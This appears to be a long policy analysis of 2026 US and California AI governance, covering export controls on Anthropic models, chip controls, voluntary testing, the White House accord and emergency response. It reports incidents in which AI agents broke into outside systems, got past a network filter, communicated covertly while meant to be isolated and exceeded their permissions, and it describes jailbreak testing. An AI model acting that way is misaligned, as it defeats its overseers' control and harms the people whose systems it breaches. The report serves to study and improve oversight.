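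Commerce published no criteria for lifting the controls. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what the criteria were and who would decide. Eight days later Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards.

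Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. These steps were probably conditions for getting the models back, although neither side has published a list of terms.

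### Whether the shutdown reduced risk

The directive changed a developer's decision about a frontier model, which none of the reporting laws has visibly done, but it is much less clear that the change made anyone safer.

Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones found the same software flaws, and all eight that it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The Commerce secretary had treated the safeguards as an emergency, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own AI testing center examined the versions from before and after the shutdown and judged both extraordinarily strong.

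Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than the bypass Anthropic described. The only benefit shown in the public evidence was a better filter, which also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. For two and a half weeks, security workers couldn't use Fable 5 to find and fix flaws. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that many of them protested in an open letter.

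The directive may have had more effect on other companies. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release, and Kessler told the hearing that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 26 another developer agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models to a small group of partners first. Seeing a competitor lose its best product overnight may have influenced that decision, though the developer might have agreed anyway.

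Export controls also cover only some of the ways a model can cause harm. The June letter didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training their successors, so it would do little about a system that escaped control inside the company. Such a letter also can't recall weights that a developer has already published. A company that could verify nationality could obey an identical letter and still serve every customer in the United States, including criminals.

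The directive was in force for only 18 days. If danger takes two years to arrive on average, the chance that it would arrive in that period was about 2.4%. But officials can send another letter whenever they see a threat, so judging the power by this one use understates its value. That value depends on whether officials learn of the danger in time, and in June they learned of it because Amazon happened to look.

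### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the law requires before the department names a new emerging technology.

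It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the best argument for Commerce, which is distillation. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, so access may gradually give away the technology. The article finds this argument weak because the rules exempt compiled software from the deemed-export provision, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

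Model weights would fit the law better, since people can copy and send them. But Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to repair the fault that worried the government.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. No court is known to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Companies therefore still have reason to fear another letter. But a company that challenged one in court might win, and a judge could suspend the order when it was most needed.

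### Four years of chip controls

Export controls on chips have a longer record than those on AI models. They matter because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
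| October 17, 2023 | BIS revises the rules and extends them to chips sent elsewhere for Chinese companies | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on China's ability to make advanced chips | Tighter |
| January 13, 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on chips by country and licenses for model weights | Tighter |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it is rescinding that rule | Looser |
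| December 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in China | Looser |
| November 16, 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the 2022 controls as an interim rule and asked for comments afterward, so a long consultation didn't delay them. It had to correct the details repeatedly. For example, its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* describes corrections to the 2023 revision.

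The Diffusion Rule shows how little an interim rule may achieve. It took effect at once, but companies had until May 15, 2025 to meet most of its requirements, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The new administration abandoned it two days before that deadline, and BIS has confirmed that nobody enforced it. The rule would have required licenses to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A year later, Lutnick had to improvise when he wanted to restrict a model, partly because his department had given up its clearest power to do so.

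Permission to sell H200 chips to China reversed a restriction that Chinese companies had faced for years. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If all were about as fast as an H200, together they could perform 10^26 operations in a day and a half at full theoretical speed. None of the chips had shipped by May 11, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

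### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could usually rent them. The 2023 rule restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly cover a data center in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold a Chinese customer time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. BIS now maintains that such rentals were always illegal.

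The new rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will give a company based in China, or in about 20 other countries under US arms restrictions, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a company renting just under the limit would need over four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. The limit applies to one data center or several linked ones, so a company could rent more chips at unconnected sites, though training a single model across them would be hard.

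Suppliers will also need licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and files monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS scheduled the rule for publication on November 19, so those customers could keep their access until about mid-February 2027.

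That makes the lag more than three years, counted from the 2023 rule that left the gap. The time needed to write the rule can't explain a delay that long. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split between agencies, and BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule has the same legal weakness as the June letter. BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use, but acted before Congress passed it.

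### Lobbying, smuggling and enforcement

Lutnick needed no vote, hearing or published finding to impose or end the June controls. Companies therefore know whom to persuade. Anthropic had to convince a handful of officials, and Nvidia mainly the president.

Enforcement can fail even when the rules stay the same. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues describe, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. By July 2026, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List, its export blacklist, since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It did not add Megaspeed until November 23, 2026.

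Lack of funding is part of the problem, and BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But more inspectors would not have helped with the H200, because the government approved those sales. The approvals covered nearly 1,200 times as many chips as the November rule lets a Chinese company rent without a license.

### Chip limits in the defense bill

Congress is now trying to put some of the limits into a statute, which would prevent a president from lifting them alone. An earlier attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defense bill. The act would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could.

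The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing requirements worldwide, with exceptions, and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before most of its requirements took effect.

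As of early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include three measures, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months;
- the Chip Security Act, under which exported chips would need a way to track their location or inventory;
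- the Match Act, which would further restrict chipmaking equipment, including equipment from allied countries.

The final text of the defense bill had not come out, and both chambers still had to pass it. The measures' chances were good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but the White House often seeks last-minute changes.

If the Blackwell ban began in January 2027, it would last until at least the middle of 2028. The chance that danger arrives within those 18 months is 53% if the average wait for it is two years, and 14% if the average is ten years. The ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to allow Blackwell sales. It would mostly protect against another reversal like the one on the H200. The tracking requirement had an effect before anyone voted on it. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip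 tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before Huang testified in the Senate, it announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

### Whether chip controls lower catastrophic risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* justifies the controls by citing China's military modernization. People who worry about AI disagree on whether the controls reduce or increase catastrophic risk.

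The argument for export controls is that developers with fewer chips take longer to train dangerous models and can run fewer copies of them. American developers then keep a lead and could use some of it for testing. Chips would matter even more if China stole an American model, as Lifland and colleagues expect it could, because China would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

The best recent evidence for this is how hard Chinese companies have tried to get American chips. They built up a rental trade across Southeast Asia and sought licenses for hundreds of thousands of H200s, which they probably wouldn't have done if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. This evidence is incomplete, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also announced that its controls had hindered China's AI capabilities, though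 it was judging its own policy.

Opponents fear that the controls turn competition into a race. If the Chinese government thinks the United States is holding it back, it may spend more on its own chips and take more risks to catch up, and American companies can then cite China as a reason not to slow down. Chip controls also don't prevent distillation, which Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek use to copy other models' capabilities. A shortage of chips gives them more reason to do this, and the copies may lack the original models' safeguards.

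In Anthropic's tests in June, almost four years after the first chip controls, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 reproduced the attack demonstration as well as the American models did. This is not strong evidence against the controls, because the task was easy enough that even Haiku 4.5 managed it.

The June directive gives clearer evidence that controls can spread competition, though it concerned a model rather than chips. Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, and Gizmodo reports that the episode deepened European leaders' worries about depending on American AI. If European governments respond by funding their own frontier developers, more companies will be racing. But the United States and China opened an AI dialogue in 2026 while most of the chip controls were still in force, so the controls don't make cooperation impossible.

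Small changes in developers' behavior could determine whether export controls reduce overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers create a 6% risk of catastrophe and Chinese developers a 4% risk. Controls that cut the Chinese risk by a quarter would lower it to 3%, but they would have no overall benefit if the added pressure to hurry raised the American risk to 7%.

The balance also depends on when danger arrives. If it arrives in 2027, it will probably come from an American company, because American companies have the most capable models. Restricting China's chips would do little about that, and the chips China already has will keep working. By the early 2030s, a continued shortage could hold Chinese developers back much further, but China would also have had years to build a chip industry that the United States can't control. So the controls probably help most if danger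 arrives between those dates, and only if American developers use their lead for safety. Chip tracking is easier to support on any timeline, because a record of where the chips are could later help both governments check compliance with an agreement to limit training.

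## Voluntary testing, company pauses and the White House accord

When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026, British officials had been testing frontier models before release for more than two years. Developers had agreed to the tests although no law required them to. This meant testing could start within months, but developers could withdraw at any time.

### Government testing institutes

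Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the week of the summit, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

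The leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, according to the AI Safety Institute's account of its methods. By February 5, 2024, 95 days after the summit, the British staff had begun testing models before release, as the AI Security Institute reported at the time. The American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added those three companies in May 2026. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have lasted more than two years, through a change of president, while Biden's reporting requirement lasted 360 days.

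The British institute can't test every model before release, so it picks those it thinks most likely to have harmful capabilities. The developer then gives the testers access, often to more than a customer would see. Under the newest American agreements, developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. Testers use these versions to measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, such as plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen.

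They also attack the protected version with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Then they report their findings to the developer, but neither institute can block a release. The developer decides whether to fix the safeguards, retrain the model, limit who gets it, delay it or release it unchanged.

A company that cooperates voluntarily can share a great deal. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the British institute on preventing biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety-monitoring models. A year later, by California's account, the state's investigators got far less from OpenAI by subpoena. The comparison is a little unfair, because the testers were helping OpenAI improve a product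 and the investigators were preparing to sue it. But a regulator that can punish a company will probably see less of its unfinished work.

The tests improve safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes working with CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities. There is much less evidence that a government test has changed the decision to release a model. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute had evaluated 22 models and found ways past every model's safeguards, but had published only two detailed evaluations. It kept the 22 models anonymous, so outsiders can't check what each developer did with the results.

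The best-known evaluation of 2026 concerned Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model by then, but security experts cited the findings widely because they gave an independent account of a danger that outsiders had known about mainly from Anthropic.

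That June, another developer agreed, at the government's request, to give its new models to a small group of partners first. It is unclear whether a test result prompted the request.

### The June 2026 testing order

President Trump nearly set up a stronger system. A draft order he was due to sign on May 21, 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release, and The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes that review as mandatory. Trump canceled the ceremony, saying the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days and made the review voluntary. Companies had reportedly worried that a longer wait would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries. The Washington Times (2026) attributes the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, and reports that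 OpenAI supported the order.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks. They had to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a "covered frontier model". With developers, they also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could:

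- ask whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners, who would get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that this section doesn't authorize a mandatory license or permit for AI models.

The order also set 30-day deadlines for measures that didn't depend on testing. Federal agencies had to strengthen their own defenses, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches. A working clearinghouse could limit the damage from any model that can hack, including models not submitted for review.

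The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was good at hiding its behavior from its developer. CAISI can still examine such models under its own agreements.

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House the next day, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Meta's presence suggests that pressure can work quickly. Six weeks earlier the administration was still urging it to submit models for review as its competitors did, according to Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026).

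The framework took 60 days, four weeks less than Commerce had needed to send out its survey under Biden's order. It is unclear exactly what the framework does, because the White House had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on it, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release.

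Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. If reviewers find a flaw that late, the company has little time to do more than add a new filter. The review also does little to address the risk that a system escapes control before release.

The secrecy makes it harder for companies to take part. Attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, and by September they were partly relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). They still had basic questions, including who would review their models. Companies that never got a briefing may not volunteer, according to industry sources in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

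Even the companies that know the terms join mainly to stay in the government's "good graces", in the words of a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That motive gives Chinese developers no reason to join, and it is less effective when the government asks for something expensive. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials resorted to export controls against Anthropic.

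### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The accord commits the companies to four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It contained no deadlines, but on December 3 administration officials and the companies agreed on dates (CNA, 2026).

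| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by December 31, 2026 |
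| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The December statement promised controls around "critical areas", but officials and companies have not fully defined these, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

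Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies are due to have auditors 93 days after signing, a year before Illinois starts to require audits. If danger arrives an average of two years after the start of 2027, the chance that it arrives during 2027 is 39%. If the average is ten years, the chance is 10%. These figures overstate the accord's advantage, because the December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and a finished audit could come much later. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which puts pressure on the auditor to stay on good terms with the company, as Saurous described in California. The board committee is supposed to make sure that problems get fixed, but none of the four layers requires a company to hold a model back until they are.

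Some of the promises add little to what developers were already doing. Many had internal safety teams, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The external auditor and the board committee are probably more of a change, at least for companies that had never let outsiders examine their controls. The firm also compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023. The federal government is again relying mainly on promises, although models are now much more powerful.

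The accord could help a later statute. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles, and legislators could build on minimum standards that companies had already tried. But the accord could also give Congress a reason to wait. It provides only that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time", and Trump has presented self-policing as an alternative to regulation. If the accord delayed a statute by a year, it would have to protect people quite well in the meantime to make up for the delay.

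Competition law may limit how closely the companies can coordinate. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies have a reason to pause together, since one that pauses alone risks losing customers, but agreeing to do so exposes them to lawsuits. Congress could remove that legal risk by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

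### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that period began when the force adopted its charter on October 15, so the report is due around February 12, 2027. The force also asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

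A report alone doesn't change any developer's obligations. The force may matter more as a way to use existing powers, because its tasks include considering how current liability law applies to AI companies. Ferguson's FTC is separately investigating several developers for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, so it might have a case against a company that claimed to follow the accord and didn't. That would give a voluntary promise some legal force. No court has tested this idea on the accord, and a company could protect itself by promising very little.

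### The companies' own pauses

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their AI agents got into outside systems. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the Press Trust of India reported the details of OpenAI's September pause.

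| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | On September 20 an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | Models had breached outside organizations during tests, as Anthropic disclosed on July 30 |
| Time to act | Announced within 29 days | Announced within five days | Disclosed on August 31 |
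| Scope | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run of this kind | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning |
| Resumption | After two weeks; the largest run on August 28 | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | Training after several weeks |

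The trigger for the September pause is disputed. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. If that is right, the company took weeks to act.

Even so, no legislature could have reacted as quickly, and no regulator had the same information. An outside inspector might never have learned that an agent in a training run had contacted a chatbot. OpenAI also gave up a valuable release. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

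The companies themselves decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume. Rivals were free to continue, and no outside body had to confirm that the new safeguards worked. A two-week pause does little by itself, because danger is unlikely to arise in any particular two weeks. The benefit depends almost entirely on what the company fixes before resuming, which outsiders can rarely check.

### When restraint becomes costly

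Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for what its models could do. A new version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is serious. If a careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument. With this exception, the policy calls for a pause mainly when the company is far enough ahead to pause without losing its lead. If dangerous systems arrive in the next few years, several companies will probably be close together then.

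The pledge lasted about 29 months. If a pledge takes effect at once and survives 29 months on average, and danger takes two years to arrive on average, the coverage formula gives 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the statute in the earlier example. This assumes that a company is no more likely to abandon its pledge when danger is near. If the company kept its word only a quarter of the time once a pause became expensive, the pledge's effective coverage would be 0.14. The company would need to keep its word almost half the time to match the statute, assuming that both removed the same share of risk.

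One company's change of policy is limited evidence. Anthropic paused some of its training that same summer, after it had dropped the pledge, so companies can pause training without having promised to. But pausing for several weeks to repair a known fault is much easier than stopping development until a hard research problem is solved. The pledge covered the harder case, and Anthropic dropped it before it was tested.

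Governments also give way to pressure, as with the veto of SB 1047 and the EU's Omnibus delay. But once a law is in force, its opponents usually need a public vote or a court ruling to remove it. A company can rewrite its own policy in a private meeting, and that policy doesn't bind its competitors even while it is in effect.

Voluntary measures work best when a company gains from them or loses little. Free testing by government specialists helps a developer find flaws before criminals do, and a shared system for patches protects its own customers. Both can start within months and may prevent real harm. A voluntary agreement to withhold a very profitable model is much more reliable if the company expects to be forced to comply if it refuses. The June export-control letter made that threat credible, although its legal basis was doubtful.

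## Emergency response after the 2026 AI agent break-ins

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it didn't realize the agents were its own until a week after the attack ended. Emergency response starts when somebody notices such an incident and ends when the victims have recovered. Governments and companies have to do most of the work beforehand, because nobody can hire specialists or pass a law during an attack that lasts two and a half days.

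*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published in 2025 by the research institute RAND, divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. The table splits escalation into notification, assessment and authority because escalation can fail in several ways, and it also adds recovery.

| Step | What happens | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
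| Detection | Someone notices that a system is out of control | Records of what agents do, alarms the agents can't disable, staff who read them |
| Notification | The discoverer tells victims and officials | Contacts who answer at night, a secure channel, a clear list of reportable events |
| Assessment | Specialists judge how serious the danger is | Technical staff with access to the model and its records, agreed levels of severity |
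| Authority to act | Someone entitled to stop the system orders it | A legal power, a named official and a deputy |
| Containment | Engineers stop the system and cut off its access | A shutdown procedure that somebody has tested, arrangements with cloud providers |
| Recovery | Victims repair the damage and investigators find the cause | Clean backups, preserved evidence, conditions for restarting |

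In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues studied the US government's readiness for three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The first scenario has since happened on a small scale, which gives the government better evidence of the danger. But the government now has a weaker right to information about that danger, because it has lost the mandatory reports it had under Biden's order.

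### Delays after the Hugging Face attack

The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out and announced this the next day. OpenAI, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research published detailed reports on August 26.

During the attack, OpenAI had the authority to switch off its agents but didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face had no control over them. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, activity that better monitoring could have detected.

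It then took a week to connect the attack with its source. Hugging Face knew by July 16 at the latest that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI had records that could show who. If Hugging Face or a government agency had been able to ask every large developer to search its records at once, OpenAI might have identified the source several days sooner. No agency is publicly known to have made such a request.

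Officials and the public waited another 37 days for the full reports. On August 18, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new evidence that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack, and reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action to establish what had happened. Congress could ask OpenAI for answers, but the evidence was in the company's own systems.

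The first warning signs may have come much earlier. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They are advocates who believe superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a reason to stress how bad the summer was. But if their dates are right, OpenAI had about two months in which detecting the breakouts could have prevented the attack.

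### Delays at Australia's Medicare portal

On June 18, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. The government had authority over the portal throughout, but it couldn't investigate the intrusion before learning of it.

The right remedy depends on when the developer discovered the access. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had failed for 12 weeks, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have helped. If it knew in June, requiring it to notify the victim could have prevented nearly all of that delay.

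In both incidents, lack of information caused more delay than lack of legal power. Suppose the chance of detecting a dangerous system in time is 20%, and each of the next four steps, including getting legal authority to act, has an 80% chance of working. The chance of containing the system is then 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 8%. Making legal authority certain raises it to 10%, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to 16%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the developer usually cooperates. If the developer refuses to stop, good monitoring achieves little unless somebody can force it to.

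### Official reactions

The first reactions in Washington were mostly inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Such investigations may uncover facts and lead to penalties, but they usually take too long to stop an attack in progress.

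On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by November 16. He asked them how to require a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down in an emergency, and how to make companies report more losses of control, according to CalMatters. The state Senate held a hearing on AI auditing in October.

The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from OES, the state disaster agency, and four outside experts. Newsom released it in Washington on November 18, 120 days after OpenAI's announcement. By comparison, the group he set up after vetoing SB 1047 took about nine months to publish its report. The break-ins were a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. They sped up the advice, but the state had not yet gained any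 new power as a result.

### California's recommendations

The new report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide how much to promise. Licensed independent organizations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Testing would continue through training, development and deployment, so it could find a danger before release. The standards would take the longest to put into practice, because the state would first have to write them and license the testers.

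The second recommendation is to widen incident reporting. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) shows. The recommendation would expand the list of reportable incidents, cut the normal deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect contractors and former employees who report dangers. These protections could help the state learn about incidents that a company has overlooked or concealed.

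The shorter deadline would have made little difference after the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. The wider definition matters more because it would cover incidents that have no victim to publicize them. Neither change would necessarily have helped Australia, because SB 53 allows OES to share reports with the federal government and other state bodies but doesn't list foreign governments.

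The report also recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The report advises against imposing a cap immediately, but *Newsom*, from the campaign site AI Special Session, argues for one now because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

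The campaign has a point, since METR's November assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. But nobody has shown what level of automation is dangerous, so a cap could be low enough to restrict ordinary coding tools or too high to have any effect. Officials could require disclosure first and use the data to choose a level, but this would work only if they could impose the cap within days of seeing a problem. A cap that needed a year of rulemaking would probably come too late on the shortest timelines.

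The fourth recommendation, emergency shutdown authority, has attracted the most attention and revives part of SB 1047.

### Whether California will act quickly

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes a bill. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The governor can call a special session, but he told reporters he needed "a partner". As of November 26, he had not called a session, and legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

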